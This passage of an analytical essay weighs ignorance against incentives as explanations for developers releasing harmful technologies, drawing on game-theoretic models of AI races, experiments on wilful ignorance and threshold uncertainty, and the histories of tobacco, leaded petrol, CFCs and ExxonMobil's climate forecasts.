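When *q* is 5%, a player gains by breaking an agreement not to build, so the agreement needs enforcement. When *q* is 20%, breaking it would lower the player's payoff by 10, so the agreement can hold without enforcement as long as each player is sure the other will keep it. The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." That is true only if the loss from a catastrophe is no larger than the gain from winning.

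The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses if the other side holds back. But it does affect how much trust a player needs. In the example, a player who thinks the other will hold back with probability *a* should hold back too if *a* is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). This minimum is 44% when *q* is 20%, and 90% when *q* is 11%. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, the 44% would rise to 62%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They could do this even in a stag hunt, if they did not trust the rival enough.

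Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries deciding whether to hurry. They assume that one of the two is certain to develop AGI first, gaining *A* while the other gains *B*. If only one hurries, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either hurries, both bear an expected loss *c*. A country that hurries alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c*.

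Suppose being first is worth 80 more than being second. If hurrying while the other country stays cautious raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, the country gains 16, so any *c* above 16 makes mutual caution stable. If hurrying raises the chance only to 55%, the country gains 4, and a much smaller risk is enough to make mutual caution stable. How much hurrying improves a country's chance of being first matters as much as the size of the prize, which is what people who call AI an arms race tend to argue about.

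Tan, Abraham and colleagues, and the LessWrong post all assume that a second racer adds no danger. In a reply under the post, its author accepts that this matters, because the loser's AI might cause a catastrophe too. Suppose that each AI fails independently with probability *q*. If both players build, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and joining a rival who is already building is worthwhile only if *q* is below *W*/*D*, which is about 11% when *D* is nine times *W*. The stag hunt then exists only when *q* is between 10% and 11%. If *q* is any higher, a player should not build even if its rival does, so no treaty or trust is necessary.

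### Restraint over time

Players essentially choose once in all these models except a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed, stop or restart at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

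If the risk of disaster from racing is low, the only stable outcome is that both firms race. If it is in a middle range, it is stable for both to race or for both to keep pace with safety research. If it is high, only keeping pace is stable. For example, suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and 10% if both kept pace. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms prefer keeping pace to racing together once that risk is above about 10% a year. The risk may have to be higher to stop one firm from breaking away to take the other's profits.

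The threat of a large shared disaster restrains these firms but not Tan's players, because a firm that stops here affects what its rival does. The rival also stands to lose all its profits, so it too has reason to stop once it is far enough ahead of safety research, whereas Tan's rival deploys regardless. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that risks which build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

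In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint harder when they can hide what they have built, because a firm can then gain a large lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge of capabilities makes racing worse. The teams in that model cannot respond to one another, so they learn only how close the race is. Firms that can respond can use the same knowledge to detect when a rival is pulling ahead.

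More transparency between rivals isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that learn of a rival's decision to stop only after a delay. Both firms race until disaster strikes if each has little confidence that the other is rational, and they almost certainly stop if each is very confident. In between, either can happen, and a shorter delay can at first make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait and see whether the other stops. Once the delay is short enough, stopping becomes self-enforcing again.

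### Grace's argument that many races are not races

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people are too quick to assume that AI development is an arms race. She compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, weapons cost 1 unit and a country with more of them takes 10 from the other, so each country builds. In a "suicide race", building destroys everything both countries have, so neither gains by building, even if the other does. In the third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A country that builds alone then expects −1, countries that both build expect −6 each, and a country that holds back while the other builds expects −10, so each does best by copying the other.

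Grace compares staying out of the suicide race to not eating sand, which people around the world manage without a treaty because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI is that dangerous, developers who understood the danger would also stop without any agreement. Those who kept going would fit the ignorance explanation, even if they sincerely blamed competition.

She gives another example in which caution is better even though the danger is small and the rival is reckless. AI without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival, which is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, puts all its effort into speed. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning, but half of its safety work benefits the rival. In her model this is the best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. She says the model is probably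 not very good and mainly shows how much the answer depends on details.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. If several cities are hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, that doesn't prove it is wise to drag in the biggest one. The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people and to dismiss attempts at agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race.

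The best reply to Grace is that players have different values of *q*, *W* and *D*. Suppose two company heads both put *W* at 10 and *D* at 90, but one puts *q*, the chance of catastrophe, at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would prefer that neither built, but once the first builds, the second expects −18 from racing and −26 from holding back, and so races too. The first would also prefer mutual restraint, worth 0, to a race, worth −4.5. Both could therefore gain from an enforced agreement, but not from one that relied on trust, because the first would build even if the second held back. One optimist is enough to start the race, as with the unilateralist's curse, but here the rival also builds, despite a higher estimate of the risk.

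People also disagree about what counts as winning and losing. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that, for people alive now, it would often be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Someone who reasons this way may put *W* close to *D*, which moves the threshold close to 50%. Grace partly anticipated this in a 2023 essay for TIME, where she wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the companies and bad for everyone else however it ends.

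Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what prevents the heads of four leading AI companies, who all say that AI is very dangerous, from arranging a pause together. She thinks they could get others to cooperate and work out how to verify a pause. But she gives no evidence that a pause would hold, and her argument requires the leaders to want one. A leader who thinks *q* is below the threshold would have reason to cheat.

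### Which assumptions can be checked

The models disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions, and some of these are easier to check than others.

| Assumption | Where it matters most | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps nearly all the gains | Tan | How long leading firms have stayed ahead, and how much late entrants earn |
| Cutting safety work makes winning much more likely | Armstrong and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues | How long safety tests delay releases, and whether a delay has cost a firm its lead |
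| The rival will go ahead whatever happens | Tan | Whether rivals slow down when one firm does, and whether outsiders can verify it |
| A second racer adds no danger | Tan, Abraham and colleagues, the LessWrong post | Tests of whether a losing firm's system could cause the same harm |
| Players agree on the chance and cost of catastrophe | Nearly all the models | Private surveys of the people who decide, though nobody can measure the true chance in advance |

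The winner-takes-all assumption is probably the easiest to study. A report for the research organisation RAND, where Abraham and colleagues also worked, describes two views of it. In one, AGI spreads as earlier technologies did, so rivals can imitate the leader and erode its advantage. In the other, AGI is unlike those technologies and the lead might be permanent. In Tan's example, if a follower could expect 25% of the gains, the point at which players rush to deploy would rise from 12.5 to 25. If the follower could expect half, there would be no rush. But past products are weak evidence about a technology that may speed up its own development.

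The hardest quantities to check are *q*, *W* and *D*, because they combine a forecast with personal values. Leaders' statements about them are also unreliable, since a company may play down danger to reassure customers or play it up to get rules that hamper rivals. Leaders' attitude to a limit that binds everyone, with inspections they trust, would be better evidence. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt should want such a limit. A developer who opposes it may expect to end up ahead in the race, or may think AI is worth the risk even if nobody else builds it, and fear of a rival is not the whole explanation in either case.

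## How incentives create ignorance, and ignorance worsens incentives

In the race models, developers know the odds of a catastrophe, and in the models of honest misjudgment, they try to estimate the odds but get them wrong. Real developers also decide how much to find out, and they sometimes benefit from not knowing. Strategic ignorance means avoiding information because having it would put one at a disadvantage or oblige one to act.

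Suppose the managers of the food additive company think there is a 50% chance that the additive is harmful. As before, selling it brings in 10, and if it is harmful it costs the company 1 and other people 30. A laboratory offers to test it for free. If the company is not liable and the managers care about nobody else, the test is worth nothing to them, because they would sell the additive whatever the result.

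Now suppose the managers were unwilling to sell an additive they knew to be harmful, or the law punished them only for doing so knowingly. Without the test, they would sell the additive and their expected payoff would be 9.5. With the test, they would sell only if the additive was safe, and their expected payoff would fall to 5. They would therefore pay up to 4.5 to avoid a free test. If the company were liable for all the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, the managers would not sell the additive untested, and the test would be worth 5 to them.

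Managers with no conscience and no legal duty have no reason to avoid the test. Strategic ignorance tempts people whom knowledge would constrain.

### The moral wiggle room experiments

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, looked for this behaviour in the laboratory. One member of each pair of participants chose between $6 and $5. Taking $6 left the partner with $1, while taking $5 gave the partner $5 as well. When the choosers could see all the figures, 74% took the $5.

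Other participants knew their own payoffs but not their partner's. The partner's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 gave the partner $5. Participants could click a button to find out which, for free. Among those whose interests conflicted with their partner's, only 37% took the $5. According to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44% of the participants who had the button never clicked it.

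Participants who did not click had a partial excuse. While they did not know which case they were in, either choice gave the partner $3 on average, so taking the $6 did no harm on average. The harm came from not looking, because a participant who looked could give up $1 to make the partner $4 better off whenever their interests conflicted.

Perhaps some people did not bother to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked participants to open one of two folders, marked as revealing or not revealing the partner's payoffs, so that both options took the same effort. Even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% chose not to know. The sample was very small, since only half of the 54 students made decisions, but the results closely matched the original ones.

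A much larger body of evidence shows a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants in total, and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* (Scientific American) reports that 55% of people behaved altruistically when they were told the consequences, and 39% when they had to ask. Those who asked were seven percentage points more likely to be altruistic than those who were told. If people had failed to ask only out of confusion or laziness, these two groups should have behaved alike.

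These figures also give a rough idea of what people who chose ignorance would have done if told the facts. If 60% of people ask and 62% of those are altruistic, they account for about 37 of the 55 percentage points of altruism among people who are told. The other 18 must come from the 40% who do not ask, so about 45% of that group would have been altruistic and the rest would have been selfish anyway. This assumes that people who ask act as they would have if told.

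Big Think notes that the participants came overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States and that each made a one-off choice in a laboratory. The rate of ignorance also varies with the setting, and ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua examined. In one study, it fell sharply when participants had to make an active choice, and further when they would see the information unless they declined it. Some of the ignorance is just inattention. This suggests that it matters whether a developer runs safety tests by default or only when somebody asks for them, since people have to want the answer to ask.

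### Shared denial

People can also receive bad news and talk themselves out of believing it. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models how this denial spreads through an organisation. Bénabou assumes that people feel good or bad now about what they expect to happen later, so an optimistic belief is pleasant even if it leads to worse decisions.

Suppose four partners share a venture equally. If all of them press on, each gains 10 if the venture is sound and loses 20 if it is not. Each partner who presses on contributes a quarter of that to everyone's result and loses 0.5 through the effort. The partners initially put the chance that the venture is sound at 80%, then get clear evidence that it is not. Each can face the evidence and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Suppose also that expecting a gain or loss of 10 feels as good or bad today as a gain or loss of 4.

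| One partner's choice | The other three face the facts | The other three deny them |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the facts | 0 | −21 |
| Denies them | −1.5 | −18.9 |

If all four partners face the facts, they stop and nobody loses anything. If one of them fooled himself, he would enjoy a hope worth 4 but lose 5.5 by carrying on. If the other three are in denial, a partner who faces the facts foresees a loss of 15 that he can't prevent, and the dread is as bad as losing another 6. If he joins in the denial, he loses 5.5 on top of the 15, but a mild hope worth 1.6 replaces the dread, so he is better off deluded. The hope is mild because someone who always explains away bad news knows that his optimism proves little, and falls back on the original odds.

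Realism and denial are therefore both stable, although denial leaves every partner far worse off. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion. It depends on the optimists harming their partners. Where other people's overconfidence helps, as in a sports team, it makes the bad news less bad and easier to face, so denial tends to limit itself.

Bénabou concludes that shared denial is most likely in ventures that use new and complex technologies, are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and involve people who cannot easily leave. Subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' view of reality when the leaders' decisions affect them more than their own decisions affect the leaders. He also explains why an organisation may want to protect dissenters in advance, even though everyone in it will want to silence them once bad news arrives.

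His evidence about organisations comes mainly from case studies and the 2008 financial crisis. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell. Banks also kept many of the securities and lost heavily. People who knew they were selling bad securities would not have bought houses at the peak or kept the securities. But optimists may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business. Laboratory experiments help with this problem because the experimenters decided who had which stake. When they made some participants buyers and others sellers at a future price, the participants' predictions of that price varied with what they stood to gain, even though they earned money for accuracy.

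Shared denial is hard to tell apart from honest misjudgment, because managers in denial believe the figures they publish. Confident internal memos therefore do not rule out the influence of incentives. Incentives are a more likely explanation if the managers stayed confident despite evidence that changed the minds of equally informed outsiders.

### Doubt in the public: the tobacco industry

A developer can also profit from other people's ignorance, as the cigarette companies did. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December, after scientists reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The following month they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette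 Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, denying there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research.

The committee they set up funded real science, but much of it concerned other possible causes of cancer. A sound study of viruses or heredity could still help the companies by making the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than it was. A 1969 memo at another company, Brown & Williamson, summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product". The company's chief lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 its chief executive and those of six other tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

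Ignorance explains the behavior of many smokers, but not that of the companies. Smokers who understood the danger would have quit, demanded lower prices or sued sooner, any of which would have made the companies bear some of the harm. The companies profited from keeping smokers in doubt because it kept the harm an externality, so they had a motive to create ignorance.

The companies also limited their own knowledge. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds abruptly closed a laboratory where its biologists were studying the effects of smoke on animals, and dismissed the scientists. A company can know the main fact and still choose not to learn the details that would prove it.

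### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Ignorance can also change the incentives of developers who would otherwise cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players each announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither binding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

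When the players know that the threshold is 150, a selfish player will keep a fair agreement if each of the others buys 15 chips, because buying 15 costs €6 and avoids a loss of €15. In his theoretical work, Barrett describes nature as enforcing such an agreement. Nobody can avoid the loss alone, so it is also stable for everyone to buy nothing, and the game resembles a stag hunt.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel picked it after everyone had bought their chips. Each chip above 100 then reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Every chip also pays each member €0.05, so an expensive chip costs €1 and brings its buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2. The group does best to buy all 200 chips, but a player who keeps back ten expensive chips saves €10 and loses €2, which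 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that cut the risk below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 166 | 158 | 77 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 3 of 10 |

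Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation. Players who did not know the threshold that would trigger it proposed and pledged more than players who did, but bought about half as many chips. Four of their groups reduced the risk of catastrophe, but only to between 80% and 93%, and the spin of the wheel then resulted in catastrophe for all four. Two groups that knew the threshold also failed, and in each a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

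The payoffs also limit how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation breaks down. A selfish buyer gains from an expensive chip only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.95/15, or about 6.3 percentage points. The range of possible thresholds could therefore be no more than about 16 chips wide, compared with 100 in the experiment. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether cooperation breaks down at such a dividing line, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. Research that gradually narrows the range could therefore have little effect for a long time and then suddenly make an agreement possible.

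Groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The players in the 2012 experiment knew the odds, which developers of a new technology seldom do. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes mixed findings on whether people cooperate even less when they don't know the odds.

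Players can still cooperate when a threshold is uncertain if they can watch and respond to one another. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's race models, a constant risk of disaster is equivalent to a threshold of unknown height that the technology may cross at any moment. But firms that see each other's decisions immediately will stop if the risk is high enough. The students in Magdeburg, by contrast, bought their chips all at once and could not respond if someone cheated.

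The players would also have gained more than €13 each, on average, from knowing the threshold. With a known threshold, each member of a group that bought 150 chips came out €1.50 ahead, while with an unknown one the average member ended up at least €11.90 behind. No player had a reason to hide the threshold, because all of them suffered the catastrophe. In the case of smoking, customers suffered most of the harm, and the cigarette companies paid to keep people unsure whether smoking was harmful. If the harm from a technology falls mainly on outsiders, its developers have little reason to locate the danger, and until it is located even well-meaning developers find it hard to agree on a limit.

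### What rivals know about one another

Developers in a race may also not know how far ahead their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams that give up safety for speed. If two states' scores (capability minus safety level) are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

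*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the race's decisiveness. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety level by 0.1 to gain speed. With *m* at 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5%, and with *m* at 20 it rises to 88%. States therefore take more risk in more decisive races.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. As in the original model, public knowledge raises the risk when the race is close and lowers it when one side is far behind. But if luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so both sides stay fairly careful. In one example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and riskier above that. Races are probably more decisive when the technology's remaining steps are well understood, which suggests that openness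 about capabilities helps most early on.

Their main historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by building quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Ignorance helped drive the race, but it can't explain all of it, because the Americans went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, after they knew they were ahead.

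In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, showing a rival that it is far behind may calm it less than Emery-Xu and colleagues predict, and mistaken fear of falling behind would be especially dangerous. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

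Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters. They find that the more the loser's safety work affects the outcome, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state then bears the full cost of its own caution in lost speed while the other shares the benefit. When neither state knows any capabilities, each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and both sides' safety counts equally, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's counted. (This holds unless they would have been completely safe.)

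### Why the developer did not know

The ignorance explanation, as defined so far, fits roughly 45% of the people who chose not to look in the wiggle room experiments. It also fits the managers who would pay to avoid a free test. Knowledge would have changed what both groups did, but they were ignorant only because it suited them. Anyone who asked whether they knew would get a truthful "no" and wrongly conclude that they only lacked better information, when they had turned it down.

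The remedy is to apply the test for the incentive explanation a second time, to the decision not to find out.

| Why the developer did not know | What would have informed it | What explains its ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| No test at the time could have revealed the harm | Nothing | The limits of foresight |
| Different staff each knew part of it | Better communication inside the company | Honest failure |
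| It skipped an affordable test because others would bear the harm | Having to pay for the harm | Incentives |
| It avoided a test because the result would oblige it to act | Having to pay whether or not it knew, or a test that happens by default | Incentives |
| It had the evidence and explained it away | A smaller stake in the answer, or protected dissenters | Incentives, through sincere belief |

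Not every skipped test is strategic, because tests cost money. One way to judge a skipped test is to ask whether a company that had to pay for all the harm would have run it. Suppose that the additive company's managers honestly put the chance of harm at 5%. If the company were fully liable, they would expect 8.45 from selling without a test. If they tested and sold only if the additive was safe, they would expect 9.5, so the test would be worth 1.05 to them. If the test costs 2, even a fully liable company would reasonably skip it, and its ignorance is honest. If the test costs 0.5, a fully liable company would run it, but a company that pays for none of the harm to others would not. The second company's managers could then truthfully say they had no idea the additive was dangerous, but they would be ignorant because other people bore the risk.

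## Telling ignorance from incentives in historical cases

Both explanations are claims about what a developer would have done if it had known more or had been made to pay for the harm. Historians can't rerun the past to test these claims, so they have to rely on evidence about what insiders knew, what they did when they learned more, how equally informed developers with different incentives behaved, and whether the people in charge were exposed to the risk themselves.

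### Four tests and how they mislead

Ignorance cannot explain a release if the people who approved it understood the harm. Even if they did not understand it, their ignorance may not have caused the release, as with the food additive.

Hindsight makes this test of knowledge look easier than it is. Suppose a company makes 100 products, five of which will turn out to be dangerous, and its engineers write one warning memo on each of those five and on each of 30 safe ones. An investigator who looks into the five dangerous products will find a warning every time. But when a manager received one of the 35 memos, the chance that its warning was correct was only one in seven.

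The surviving documents are not a fair sample. Many become public through lawsuits, in which lawyers search for memos that help their side. Companies also decide what to keep and what to release. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, the archives of the companies that sold leaded petrol may still hold thousands of unreleased pages.

A developer's response to new information is better evidence than a memo, but new evidence of harm tends to bring new laws, lawsuits and competing products, which change the developer's incentives at the same time. People looking back also tend to think the evidence became convincing earlier than it did.

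Comparing developers can help distinguish ignorance from incentives. If two firms have the same information but different payoffs, and only one continues, the payoffs probably explain the difference. The comparison does not show whether managers deliberately weighed the payoffs or came to believe what suited them, as in Bénabou's model of shared denial. It is also hard to make, because firms that quietly drop a dangerous product leave few records and are rarely sued.

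Finally, an executive who takes the same risk as the public probably believes it is small. This is the weakest test, because people can expose themselves for show, or to less of the risk than their customers face, and they may still ignore the harm to everyone else.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. GM, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey then sold it through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

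Warnings about the additive came before its first sale. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark called it "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, asked DuPont's chairman about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously and had no experimental data, but were confident that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

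Midgley took a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. About a year later, in October 1924, he poured tetraethyl lead over his hands in front of reporters and said he could do so every day without risk. His willingness to expose himself suggests that he believed in his product. But he was trying to calm a scandal, and a few minutes' contact could not show that the product was safe for workers who breathed the vapour all day, or for children who would breathe street dust for years.

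The scandal was at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, where five of the 49 workers had just died and another 35 had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. The companies blamed careless workers. But Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, cites a confidential DuPont report acknowledging that all three companies already knew how hazardous the substance was. DuPont's engineers had also visited Bayway the month before and found the precautions "grossly inadequate", so ignorance does not explain the harm to workers.

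The harm to the public is less clear. At the Surgeon General's May 1925 conference, most public health experts opposed a ban without firmer proof. Frederick Flinn, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote privately that he was "confused as to whether it is a real public health hazard", although he was convinced there was some danger. Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist in industrial disease who was secretly a consultant to Ethyl, agreed with a colleague in a private letter that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that progress would stop if people applied such a rule. His letter fits the value explanation, though Ethyl was paying him and the public had no say in the trade-off.

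Company men also misled the public about the alternatives to lead. Midgley told chemists in 1925 that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". According to Kovarik, Midgley and his colleagues had studied alcohol blends for years, and a Standard Oil executive wrote to GM later that year that petrol blended with benzene was "equal or superior" to Ethyl's at preventing knock. Lead was cheap, at about a penny a gallon, and in 1923 Midgley had estimated that it could earn about $36 million a year. Some oil companies sold high-octane petrol without lead, but they were competing with Ethyl and may not have been thinking of health, so their conduct is a poor comparison.

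The strongest evidence concerns research. GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes. By August 1924 Ethyl was asking for a contract that would let it approve the government's findings before publication, and it later got one. An expert committee then studied 252 men in seven months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the work, which the government never did. For some forty years the leading researcher on the subject was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who argued that lead was harmless below a threshold and that the public was far below it.

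Independent evidence came in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. The next year Kehoe assured a Senate committee that leaded petrol posed no public health problem. Patterson lost research funding, and members of his university's board who worked in the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

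So the companies were partly ignorant of the harm to the public, but they had chosen who would investigate it. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned the 1925 conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described the same problem in 1980.

### CFCs

Midgley also led the GM team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants such as ammonia, which were much more dangerous to have in a kitchen. No feasible test at the time could have shown that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air* that scientists needed an instrument invented by James Lovelock to show, in the early 1970s, that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland then worked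 out in 1974 how those CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The original release was therefore close to a pure case of ignorance.

After 1974 every producer had access to the same published theory. *Multinational Monitor* (1990) reports that a vice president of DuPont, the largest producer with about a quarter of the world's capacity, told Congress that the theory was "purely speculative". DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, helped pay for that research, and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results.

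In 1975 Johnson Wax, which used CFCs only as the propellant in its spray cans, announced that it would stop using them. It could switch to something else and win goodwill from worried shoppers, whereas DuPont's business was making the chemical. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments had rejected a ban. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic had access to the same science, so the difference in their conduct came from customers and regulators.

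DuPont also responded to evidence. Official estimates of future ozone loss had reached 16% by 1980, but fell to between 2% and 4% in the next few years, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The lower estimates were one reason to stop, and another was that customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were on sale. In 1986 DuPont gave the incentive explanation unusually plainly, saying that safe alternatives existed for some uses but that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to bring them into production.

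In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September the company supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial position mattered at least as much as the science. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price, only a few firms had the skill to make them, and there would be no market for them until governments restricted CFCs. DuPont's support for the 1987 Montreal Protocol also depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it, as one would expect of a firm that feared its rivals.

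On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request to stop producing CFCs, writing that the "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that Heckert wrote again within days to say that DuPont would phase out CFCs. One of DuPont's own scientists had sat on the panel, though he may not have been free to share its findings early.

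Judged by those three weeks alone, DuPont seems to have followed the evidence. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. That may well be true, because according to Maxwell and Briscoe the company had settled the commercial question in 1986. The new evidence probably determined when DuPont left the business, and the prospect of better profits elsewhere made it willing to leave.

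### ExxonMobil's climate projections

In ExxonMobil's case, historians can check both what insiders knew and how accurate it was. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific articles by company scientists. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, which Supran and colleagues compared with observed temperatures up to 2019.

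Ten of the 16 forecasts agreed with the observed warming within the margins of error, and 12 did after an adjustment for how much greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate had actually changed. On average, the forecasts put the warming at 0.20°C a decade, which matched independent scientists' forecasts from the period within the margin of error.

They also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores 0%. If the world warms by 0.2°C a decade, for example, a forecast of 0.25°C scores 75%, because its error is a quarter of the no-warming forecast's. The company's forecasts averaged 67%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the scenario.

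Publicly, however, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about its main causes in 2013.

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry, and the only internal documents available are those that have become public. Exxon's archive might contain worse forecasts that nobody has seen. But half of the 16 forecasts came from published papers, so nobody could have selected them from secret files. By the researchers' own figures, the published forecasts scored about 74% on average, against about 60% for the internal ones. Selective release therefore does not account for the result. The higher published scores also mean that Exxon was not hiding better science than everyone else had.

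Hindsight matters more, because an Exxon manager who read the 1982 briefing could not know that its forecast would prove accurate, only that it was the best available. That would have justified saying in public that the warming was likely and its size uncertain, but not saying that no reasonable prediction was possible.

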